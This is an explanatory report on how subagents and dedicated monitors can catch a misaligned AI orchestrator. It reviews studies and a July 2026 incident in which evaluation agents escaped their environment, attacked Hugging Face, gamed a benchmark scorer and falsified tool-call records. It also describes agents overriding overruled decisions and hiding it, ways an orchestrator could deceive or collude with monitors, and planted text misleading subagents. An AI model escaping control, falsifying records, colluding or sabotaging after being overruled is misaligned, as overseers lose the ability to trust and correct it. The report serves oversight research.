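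The takeover results also suggest that having several potential witnesses may not help much. If eight agents decide independently and at least one reports in 7% of runs, each agent reports less than 1% of the time. The whistleblowing figures aren't directly comparable because they count individual engineers. If four engineers each had a 37% chance of reporting and decided independently, at least one would report in 84% of runs. But agents that share a model may well not decide independently.

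Reporting recovered only in the whistleblowing scenario, where it rose from its low point to 68% at step 190 before falling back to 53%. Zarov and colleagues found no significant difference between that scenario's first and last checkpoints, so the evidence for a decline over the whole of training comes from the other two scenarios.

A refusal without a report is much less useful to an operator than a report. If a subagent quietly declines to join an attack, the operator doesn't learn that anyone proposed one. The orchestrator could then give the harmful task to another subagent, perhaps with a more convincing explanation.

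None of the three scenarios has a harmless twin, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for them. A separate experiment provides a little evidence. Agents shared a fishing ground and could report each other to an authority. They took close to the sustainable quota, the fish stock never collapsed, and no agent contacted the authority at any checkpoint. The step-50 model, which produced a report in every takeover run, evidently did not report indiscriminately. But the fishing agents had little cause for alarm. A careful subagent in Case B's harmless twin would have more, because it would find customers' keys in the crash reports.

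The scenarios also do not test a subagent against its orchestrator. The proposed wrongdoing was easier to notice than it would be in Case A or Case B, because it was plain to see, whereas a misaligned orchestrator would try to hide its own. Agents might be more reluctant to report a superior, or they might take a superior's misconduct more seriously, and the study can't show which. The model is also well below the frontier in general ability.

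### Whether training teaches subagents to defer

Zarov and colleagues call the decline an "insularity problem". They hypothesise that training gave the agents no way to report outside the organisation and no reward for doing so, and that the agents therefore learned to focus on their own group. Over the same period, the agents became more helpful to one another. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% towards 60%.

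The experiments do not establish that this is the cause. The researchers did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same computing power, so they cannot separate the effect of a shared reward from that of further training. They point out that single agents have reported less when tasks were more complex or when the agents had alternatives to reporting. A lack of rewards for reporting also does not easily explain the recovery in the whistleblowing scenario, since training did not start to reward reporting.

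More broadly, training any subagent to be useful could make it worse at noticing an orchestrator's misconduct. Nearly all the orchestrators it works with in training are honest, so stopping to question an odd instruction usually wastes time and leaves more of the task unfinished. A subagent that does this earns a lower reward than one that assumes the orchestrator has a good reason. After enough training, the subagent may give its orchestrator the benefit of the doubt by default.

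Shen and colleagues' transcripts fit this argument. The researchers conclude that agents trained to be helpful tend to accommodate requests from other agents as well as users, which weakens the refusals that restrain single agents. Agents also stopped writing to others that refused to take part or raised concerns, so the agent that assembled the final proposal heard mainly from those that had cooperated.

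However, the consultancy agents sent their objections to colleagues and had no channel to a human supervisor. The study shows that objections within a group can disappear, but not whether the agents would have used an independent channel if they had known about one.

Other results count against a general tendency to defer. Avalon's agents refused to join the cyberattack throughout training, even under sustained pressure from the accomplices. They also reviewed each other's work more often as training went on, probably because an uncaught error lowers the whole organisation's reward. A useful subagent should therefore learn to question an orchestrator that is about to make a serious mistake.

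Training subagents on a shared reward could teach them to catch an orchestrator's mistakes without teaching them to report its dishonesty, because dishonesty may not lower the reward. In Case A, the orchestrator's claim that all tests passed might raise the organisation's score if the grader believed it. The testing subagent would share that higher score, so it would gain nothing by exposing the lie.

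Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, each with 3 to 16 agents, and varied the share of agents prompted to ignore ethics. Proposals scored higher on ethics when a larger share of agents had ordinary prompts, but even a few agents prompted to ignore ethics lowered the scores of a mostly honest group. Organisations with a hierarchy or a central hub, which most resemble an orchestrator with subagents, scored slightly lower on ethics than other designs. The scores measure only the group's proposals, so they don't show how many honest agents noticed the problem.

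Better models may defer less. That would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that the ethics gap was smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 in two of three settings. Developers could also directly reward reporting, which Zarov and colleagues intend to try. The training would need to include harmless runs as well as harmful ones and penalize false alarms, because otherwise a model could earn the reward by reporting everything.

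### What developers ask of a subagent with doubts

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. When a Claude orchestrator instructs Claude subagents, Anthropic wants each subagent to treat the orchestrator as an operator, a user, or both. An operator is a company or person that builds on Claude, and Claude should treat it like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer".

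Claude should therefore follow even unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. It should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows, and it should not help with serious wrongdoing. These rules give a subagent grounds to refuse an openly harmful task, but they offer little protection in Case B, where each task has a plausible reason on its own.

The constitution also asks Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked to fix, and to tell the user if it can't find a real solution to failing tests instead of rigging the tests. But a subagent's user may be the orchestrator. In Case A, the testing subagent could follow this guidance perfectly by telling the orchestrator about the three failures, and the company would still hear that every test had passed.

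The orchestrator treats whatever a subagent returns as information, not as an instruction. This is sensible because a hijacked subagent could otherwise take control of an honest orchestrator, but it also means that an orchestrator can ignore a subagent's objection.

A company that wants subagents to monitor the orchestrator could use the same system of roles. Under the constitution, operators typically get more trust than users. If the company wrote the subagents' standing instructions and the orchestrator wrote only the task prompts, the subagents would have reason to treat the company as the operator and the orchestrator as a user. A standing instruction to report contradictions to the company would then outrank a request from the orchestrator to keep quiet. This follows from Anthropic's description of the roles, but no published test appears to show whether subagents would act this way.

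OpenAI also ranks the sources of instructions. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company describes its assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, and aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the spec's core is a "chain of command", which settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Each instruction and each OpenAI policy has a level of authority.

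This ranking of instructions helps a subagent whose orchestrator tells it to break a developer's rule. In Case A, though, the orchestrator asks only how many tests ran and how long they took, which doesn't conflict with any higher instruction. The subagent can obey every instruction correctly while its orchestrator lies to someone else. A developer would have to specifically instruct the subagent to report what the tests showed.

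*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the constitution for hardly considering communication between agents or between different models. The constitution does include brief guidance on orchestrators, and Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on systems with several agents.

### Giving reports somewhere to go

Reporting an orchestrator to its operator is a smaller step than whistleblowing as scholars usually define it. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition in which someone with privileged access breaks a duty of secrecy to disclose an organisation's wrongdoing to an outside body that could put it right. A subagent has no duty to keep the orchestrator's secrets from the company that runs them both.

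A developer could therefore discourage models from contacting regulators or journalists on their own initiative and still want subagents to report to their operator. In the Avalon results, reporting recovered in the whistleblowing scenario, which involved an outside regulator, but reports to the evaluations team about a cyberattack, which are closer to upward monitoring, disappeared.

Slavkovik and colleagues consider reports about other agents perhaps the hardest kind of machine whistleblowing to justify, because it is unclear how much one agent knows about another's behaviour. Their proposed reporting system is for disclosures about the company that made the agent, but much of it would also suit upward monitoring. It has four parts:

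- The institution monitors events for breaches of its rules.
- Agents report through authorised channels, starting with internal compliance. In urgent cases, they can go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator.
- The institution screens each report. It checks whether the agent had legitimate access to what it disclosed, whether the claim is coherent, and whether reliable evidence such as logs contradicts it.
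- It protects the reporter by replacing its name with a pseudonym, and guards against false reports. Only designated investigators can look up the real identity, and the system logs each time they do.

Screening could remove many false alarms with little work. In the database example, an investigator would only need to open the database. The pseudonym is useful if an orchestrator can retaliate, as Avalon's CEO could by firing specialists at any time. But the fusion centre, which combines the reports, needs to know the reporter's role, because a warning about test results deserves far more weight if it comes from the testing subagent than from one that never saw them. The operator would therefore have to hide the reporter's identity from the orchestrator but not from the fusion centre.

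Slavkovik and colleagues note that European Union law gives human whistleblowers similar support. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires effective reporting channels inside and outside the organisation, proper investigation of reports, and protection from retaliation. Employees need protection because they could lose their jobs and reputations. A subagent usually exists only until its task ends, so a clear channel and an explicit instruction to use it probably matter more than protection.

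People also fail to report what they notice. Zarov and colleagues compare their results with research on human bystanders, who each leave it to others to act, and with research on whistleblowing that treats recognising wrongdoing and reporting it as separate steps. Employees expose some frauds, and their tips can be compared with the work of external auditors, but a survey of discovered frauds doesn't give a detection rate for either group because it leaves out the frauds that nobody found. Suppose employees expose 20 of 100 frauds, external auditors find 2, others find 18, and 60 never come to light. Tips then account for half of the known frauds, although employees exposed only a fifth of the total.

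An operator can also read subagents' reasoning, which employers cannot do with staff. At Avalon's checkpoints from step 150 to step 180, nearly every cyberattack run contained an agent that considered alerting humans, although almost none did so. A monitor that read all transcripts and flagged such thoughts might have caught most of those runs. Zarov and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the agents' written reasoning remained informative and similar thoughts were rare in harmless runs. At step 200, even a monitor that found every thought of alerting humans would have caught at most 70% of cyberattack runs.

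The other option is to ask the subagents directly. Anthropic concludes from its experiments that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but wasn't disposed to act on this without prompting. The software that runs the subagents could ask each one the same question when it finishes, such as whether anything in its task prompt turned out to be untrue, and send the answers straight to the operator. A subagent would no longer have to decide whether to speak up, although it could still overlook a contradiction or give an incomplete answer.

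## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of both

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Some of them gave orders to others, hundreds could see what was happening, and OpenAI's systems recorded nearly all of it. The incident shows what agents did when they saw real misconduct and gives some idea of what a dedicated monitor could have caught.

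Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's own technical report also covers the company's safeguards and response. The investigators' remit did not include those subjects, and they did not check OpenAI's claims about them.

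### An orchestrator nobody appointed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

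Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in an internal software service. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

One agent became an informal orchestrator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with the orchestrator.

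Unlike the orchestrators in Case A and Case B, the orchestrator in this incident did not hide its purpose from its subagents. It told them in its messages that it wanted to make cheating look legitimate. The incident is therefore a weak test of whether subagents can notice concealed misconduct, but a good test of what they do once they know about it.

It was also not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments once the attack was under way, but other agents led it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the results suggest that most of the attackers were closer to volunteers than to subordinates.

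A monitor that read only the informal orchestrator's transcript would have found ample evidence of cheating, since more than 15% of the orchestrator's assignments were about manipulating transcripts, but it would have missed much of the attack. OpenAI also could not have known in advance which of tens of thousands of transcripts would belong to an orchestrator, so it would have needed to monitor all of them.

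### What the agents knew and whom they told

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. They generally seem to have understood that the attack was outside their task. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues searched for signs of this, agents often described the activity as unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. One explained its decision to carry on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

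A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

The investigators then searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had tried to alert a human or considered it. They found between three and six real examples of agents considering it, but none of them tried. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. The search may have missed some cases, because the language model used for it overlooked other kinds of behaviour. But OpenAI's timeline contains no warning from an agent either.

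If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 0.5% chance of alerting staff, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one did. But the agents were far from independent, which made this a large-scale case of correlated errors. About 95% of them ran on the same internal research model, and all of them were in much the same situation.

The result is bleaker than in Avalon-M1's reconstruction of the incident, where a monitor that searched for thoughts of alerting humans might have caught most runs. Here, such a monitor could have found at most a handful of transcripts. But even one flag might have been enough if it had arrived early and someone had acted on it.

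The agents did raise objections with each other. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first complied. A third found a private key in some logs and called on the board, not on OpenAI, to contain the problem urgently. Some agents could evidently recognise a breach and speak up about it, but they treated the group as the authority. As in Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the objections stayed among the agents.

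### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI had long monitored the chain of thought of its internal coding agents, but it says this monitoring focused on coding rather than on research work such as evaluations. The report implies, without stating outright, that no such monitor covered the ExploitGym runs when it claims that OpenAI's current system, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

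This is the company's own counterfactual, and the report gives no data to support it. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what had happened. The report omits which activity would have triggered the alert and how many false alarms the system raises, but readers can use its timeline to check whether there was anything to detect that early.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours before the first breach |
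|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | 77 |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 61 |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run their own code in a system that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up | 44 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share working Hugging Face credentials | 19 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's servers first disclose internal data to the agents | 0 |

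The claim is plausible because three serious violations happened more than a day before the breach. But an alert on 9 July could have spared Hugging Face and still come too late for Modal's customer.

Misconduct would also have been unusually easy to spot in the transcripts because, by both accounts, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They often planned how to get past automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents wanting to hide anything from humans. A monitor might do worse with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less.

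A monitor would have had many chances to detect the agents as well. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of detecting each one, it would have had a 93% chance of flagging at least one. Makins and colleagues found that coordination made individual agents harder to catch, but in this incident it led the agents to leave evidence in hundreds of transcripts.

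False alarms are the harder problem. An honest ExploitGym run also consists of hacking, so its transcript looks alarming to anyone who doesn't know the rules of the task. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and the monitor flagged 1% of the harmless ones, staff would receive about 190 false alarms over the whole evaluation, while the first 53 agents on the board would produce two or three correct flags. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters makes this objection to chain-of-thought monitoring in general, arguing that detecting misconduct in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. Gleave, speaking in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), is more hopeful, pointing out that the logs existed, so a company could build real-time alerts even if false alarms were too common for the system to block actions by itself.

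OpenAI ran its "auto-review" monitor, a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect, on transcripts from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is the most direct evidence of what a dedicated monitor would have detected, but OpenAI reports no results for honest ExploitGym runs. OpenAI also says the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the evaluation's outputs as unsafe. Those safeguards look for dangerous hacking in general, so they would probably have flagged honest attempts too.

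An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

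A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, while the leaders responsible for incidents still did not appreciate the message board's significance. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when a security tool picked up unusual activity in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach three days earlier.

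Each time, OpenAI's incident responders learned of the problem from its effects on computers and networks, not from an agent's report or a transcript monitor. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The June alert was accurate, so if this rule had been in place, staff should have paused the run.

### Reading the transcripts afterwards

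The independent investigators needed a lot of computation to read such a record thoroughly. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens each. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed large trees of subagents. The work used about $400,000 in free API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), or around $300 per transcript, although these figures also include analysing the message board.

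These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but without AI help they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

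The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

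GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. A dedicated monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may share their excuses and blind spots.

The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check showed that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, so they left out most of the evidence that an all-transcripts monitor would need. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided a set covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because technical resets had wiped parts of the record.

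The fuller set also revealed that agents had falsified some of the records. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had set up no such check. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls whose recorded command or output did not match what had happened. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more careful falsification, which would have been harder to spot. They saw no sign that any agent had managed to alter earlier entries.

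OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

Because some entries were falsified, a monitor had more reason to trust the agents' own words than the tool records, which is the reverse of the usual order. The agents in these transcripts showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, and some of them wrote in it that the false result was a test. Setting up the falsification also left visible traces, but a monitor that saw only tool calls and outputs would have missed the clearest evidence that some of these records were false.

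Even a monitor that had access to everything had to search for the right kind of misbehavior. An early search for deception in general missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators discovered them in follow-up work, then searched specifically for tampering and found many more. That search still missed some, including one by the agent that had founded the board.

### Differences from an ordinary orchestrator and its subagents

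This evidence comes from a single incident. The 700 attackers ran mostly on one model and constantly influenced each other, so their behaviour does not provide 700 independent observations. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it. OpenAI also ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards its customers' agents have.

The agents were also peers. The informal orchestrator had only the authority the others gave it, and it had not written their original tasks. A real subagent might be more deferential, but it might also be more willing to report, because it would usually be doing honest work. Most of these agents were trying to cheat. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the overwhelming majority of the agents active on the board had impossible tasks. They had found the board while looking for a way around the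 rules, and reporting the others would have meant exposing themselves.

Neither account mentions a channel through which the agents could have reached OpenAI's staff, or an instruction to report misconduct. The few agents that considered reporting wrote as though no channel existed. The agents' silence therefore shows what happens when an operator does not set up upward monitoring. A clear channel might have produced a better result, although the Avalon agents had one and stopped using it.

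The evidence for the dedicated monitor has a different weakness. OpenAI reports what its monitor would have caught but not how often it would have been wrong. OpenAI could measure both by running the monitor on the incident's transcripts and on honest ExploitGym runs from the same week.

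## How each monitor can be misled

The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to deceive the humans responsible for them. A misaligned orchestrator might try much harder, and its methods would depend on whether subagents or a dedicated monitor watched it. It has far more control over what its subagents see and do than over what a dedicated monitor sees and does, but it still writes part of the record that the monitor reads.

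### What the orchestrator controls

| What the orchestrator might influence | Subagents as watchers | Dedicated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The orchestrator writes the task prompts | The operator writes them |
| Evidence | The orchestrator chooses the task and the context, though a subagent can open files itself | The operator chooses the record, but the orchestrator wrote much of it |
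| Who does the watching | The orchestrator can drop a subagent and start another | The operator chooses the monitor |
| Where findings go | To the orchestrator, unless the operator adds a channel | Usually to the operator |
| Feedback | Replies show whether a subagent believed a false statement | None, if the monitor reports only to the operator |

An orchestrator's power to replace subagents matters most when their objections go back to the orchestrator. Suppose each subagent has a 90% chance of refusing a harmful task, independently of the others. An orchestrator that can try ten of them will find a willing one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If half of the refusals also produce a report to the operator, the orchestrator's chance of finding a willing subagent before the first report falls to about 18%, because each new attempt could also alert the operator.

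A dedicated monitor avoids most of these dependencies, but anything the orchestrator writes can still affect the monitor's judgement. Plausible technical justifications did so in Storf and colleagues' tests. An operator can remove the orchestrator's prose from the record, as Anthropic does for its auto-mode classifier, but this also removes any admission the prose contains.

### Workers under a hidden coordinator

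*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested what happens when an agent secretly controls the messages other agents receive. Each of its 365 simulations had five agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader, some had no leader, and in 120 runs one agent was a hidden coordinator. At set points in the discussion, the hidden coordinator edited and redistributed messages, which reached the four workers as an announcement that "Team policy has been updated". The workers were told only that they were equal members of a team.

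Fukui searched the workers' public and private writing for words such as "orchestrator", "censored" and "hidden" to check whether any worker had identified the disguised coordinator. The search found 16 matches in 260 worker turns, all false positives. Twelve came from discussions of censorship about Tiananmen, and four described marginalised groups as hidden from society.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Four workers taking 15 turns each in 120 runs would produce 7,200 worker turns, and Fukui does not explain why the search covered only 260. The search would also have missed a worker that asked where the policy updates came from without using any of the listed words. Nobody had asked the workers to look for interference. Subagents usually know that they have an orchestrator, so a misaligned orchestrator has to hide its purpose rather than its existence.

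The coordinator was also not malicious. Its instructions were to organise the discussion and manage progress, so the workers had no harmful plan to discover. The study has a single author, and apart from 26 pilot runs with Llama 3.3 70B, all its results come from one model.

In about half the runs, the groups reviewed a software specification. Fukui had planted three errors in most of these documents, including a database query that an attacker could exploit. By his keyword scoring, every group found at least one error, whether or not it had a hidden coordinator. This suggests that workers can notice a problem in a document they read themselves even when a coordinator controls the messages. But the coordinator was not trying to conceal the errors, and the scoring was so loose that it found at least one match in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors. The specific terms for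 the database flaw were more informative, averaging 10.6 matches with the flaw and 2.9 without it.

The hidden coordinators wrote privately much more often than the workers did. In groups with detailed ethical instructions, private monologue made up 44% of a coordinator's actions in the ethical discussions and 11% of a worker's. Fukui interprets this as a sign of "dissociation". A simpler explanation is that the coordinator had less reason to address the members, because its instructions said they could not directly see its statements. Whatever the cause, a monitor that read the coordinator's private writing would have had a large source of evidence that the workers lacked.

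### Misleading many watchers at once

Subagents have an advantage in numbers. If an orchestrator can deceive any one subagent 80% of the time, and eight subagents have the relevant evidence and make independent errors, it deceives all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). A single monitor would have to resist deception 83% of the time to do as well. Subagents can lose most of this advantage if they make the same errors, and those without relevant evidence don't add to it.

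An orchestrator that needs to lie to its subagents can tell them all the same story or tell each a different one. Using the same story makes their errors more correlated, but one subagent with contrary evidence can disprove it for everyone. Using different stories avoids this risk but leaves contradictory statements in the task prompts, where a monitor could compare them. In Case B the orchestrator avoids both risks because it doesn't need to lie to any subagent.

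The operator could also run several dedicated monitors, each using a different model. They would all read the same misleading record, but the orchestrator would not know which arguments had convinced which monitor.

### Accusing an honest orchestrator

Each additional watcher can also misjudge an honest orchestrator. Suppose the testing subagent in Case A finds three failures. The orchestrator then has another subagent repair the code and rerun the tests, and all 412 pass. If the operator shows the final report to the first testing subagent, it may accuse the orchestrator of lying because the report contradicts its own results. Those results are real but out of date, and a monitor with all the transcripts could find the later test run.

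Language models sometimes make accusations even when they are told that nothing harmful happened. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which one AI model places another in simulated situations and a third judges the result. Some of the tested models tried to expose companies for explicitly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were responding partly to a familiar kind of story, in which an employee discovers a company's secret. A monitor could report an honest orchestrator for the same reason if the orchestrator's work resembles such a story.

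Dedicated monitors can make similar mistakes. Anthropic found that the judging model sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned against its explicit instructions, apparently to point out something it had seen. Adding other categories, such as "warrants attention", sometimes helped. This observation was informal, but it suggests that operators should give both subagents and dedicated monitors a way to report something odd without alleging misconduct.

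A mistaken subagent can do more damage than a mistaken monitor because the subagent has tools. In a simulation published by Anthropic and described by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude raised a safety concern about a new model. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the decision and coached her on whistleblowing.

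Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested 12 models in another simulated dispute at an AI laboratory. The agent had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had told it the decision was final. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7 of 20, but both told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

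The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so these rates do not predict how often it would happen in ordinary work. But they show that an agent may do more than report when it believes those in charge are wrong. A subagent that wrongly suspected its orchestrator could sabotage an honest job, whereas a monitor that can only return a score could not. Operators can reduce this risk by letting subagents send reports without giving them any new power to intervene.

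### Planted evidence and floods of reports

Someone outside the company might also want to stop an honest orchestrator. Subagents read web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written, and this text can change what the subagents do. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) wrote comments that encouraged unsafe code and appeared to come from the software's maintainers. They put these comments in program files and studied the cases in which a model followed them. Planted text could similarly lead a subagent to report an orchestrator that had done nothing wrong, or not to report one that had.

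False evidence may be enough to make a model report wrongdoing, even without an explicit instruction to report. *Claude 4 You*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's safety tests, notes that Claude Opus 4 might alert the authorities if someone gave it suitable tools, told it to take initiative and fooled it into believing that a serious crime was under way. No published experiment appears to have measured how often planted content causes subagents to accuse their orchestrator.

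Hostile text can also mislead a dedicated monitor if its record includes tool outputs, which is why Anthropic withholds them from its auto-mode classifier. Operators can't protect subagents this way, because subagents often have to read such material to do their jobs, and reading it gives them first-hand evidence. The operator's best protection is to check the reported fact at its source, which works even if the subagent had read hostile text.

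False reports also make true ones harder to find. Suppose staff can investigate 20 reports a day, 400 arrive, and one is true. If they pick reports at random, they have a 5% chance of reaching the true one that day. An orchestrator could make this worse without sending any reports itself, since it decides how many subagents to start and what they work on. A dedicated monitor that gives one score per run is less exposed to this problem, because the number of scores does not grow with the number of subagents.

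Provoked reports also lower Chair and Varshney's weights. Suppose a subagent detects 25% of harmful runs. If provoked reports raise its false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%, the evidence in each of its reports falls from 4.6 bits to 1.3 (log₂ 2.5). Grouping reports by run would keep one noisy run from filling the queue, but the true report could still be lost among trivial ones from the same run. Staff could start with the reports whose evidence is easiest to check.

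### Collusion between the watcher and the watched

The subagents discussed so far have been honest, if sometimes mistaken, but subagents could also side with the orchestrator. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies this problem in human organisations, where a principal hires a supervisor to report on an agent's work. In upward monitoring, the operator is the principal, the subagent is the supervisor, and the orchestrator is the agent. The subagent has less authority than Tirole's supervisor, but both have information that the principal lacks.

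In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. A principal who can observe all payments can solve this by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that lying brings no gain, and making the worker's pay depend on the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two will agree on whichever report earns them the most together and share the money. Tirole concludes that the engineer is then "completely useless" as a supervisor.

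In a simplified version, the pair receives a total of V if the subagent reports a clean run and r if it reports misconduct. If these amounts depend only on the report, the pair will always choose a clean report when V is greater than r, and always report misconduct when r is greater. The report is then the same for harmful and harmless runs, so it provides no information about which one occurred.

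Now suppose the operator has some other way to discover misconduct. After a clean report on a harmful run, it finds the truth with probability q and takes an amount F from the pair. The pair will report truthfully in both kinds of run if:

V − qF < r < V

The left side makes a false clean report unprofitable, and the right side does the same for a false accusation. If V is 10, F is 20 and q is 0.2, any r between 6 and 10 works. If q is zero, no r satisfies both conditions. This agrees with Tirole's remark that the principal can make a supervisor useful again by tying its reward to an observable outcome correlated with the true quality. The simplified version ignores risk aversion, which matters in his full model.

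A misaligned orchestrator may also value the success of its plan. If a clean report on a harmful run is worth an extra G to it, the condition becomes V + G − qF < r < V, which is possible only if qF is greater than G. In the example, qF is 4, so if G were 5, no payment would work. The subagent's reports would again be uninformative unless the operator improved its independent checks or raised the penalty.

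The condition changes when nobody can fabricate evidence. If the operator accepts only test results signed by the testing software, the subagent can hide failed tests but cannot invent them. It then cannot make a false accusation, so the upper limit on r disappears and the operator can raise the reward for reporting misconduct. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) showed that collusion costs the principal nothing extra in its model when the supervisor's report is "hard" information of this kind.

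A supervisor can also collude by agreeing not to look for evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include agents that pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. A colluding subagent might similarly avoid opening an incriminating file, which would leave it with no hard evidence to report.

Subagents do not receive wages, so their closest equivalent is the reward they earn in training. If subagents share the orchestrator's reward, as in Avalon-M1's training, they automatically share in its gains and no secret deal is necessary. After training, a deal would be harder to keep. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce such deals, and that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A subagent that exists for one task has little opportunity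 to collect a favour later.

If the orchestrator and its subagents run on one misaligned model, the subagents might stay silent without any bargain because they share the orchestrator's goal. A dedicated monitor running on that model would have the same motive. In other simulations, Lynch and colleagues found models that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, and listed protecting another model among the motives for misalignment. The orchestrator does not control a separate monitor's instructions, but the monitor may still share the orchestrator's aims, which is the main reason to use a trusted model as the monitor.

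No published experiment appears to have measured how often subagents collude with an orchestrator they were supposed to watch.

### Leniency towards one's own work

Models can also judge misconduct leniently without intending to help anyone. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the same action in different settings. In one, the model reviewed the action in a new conversation. In others, it rated the action just after taking it, either in the same reply or when asked in the next turn.

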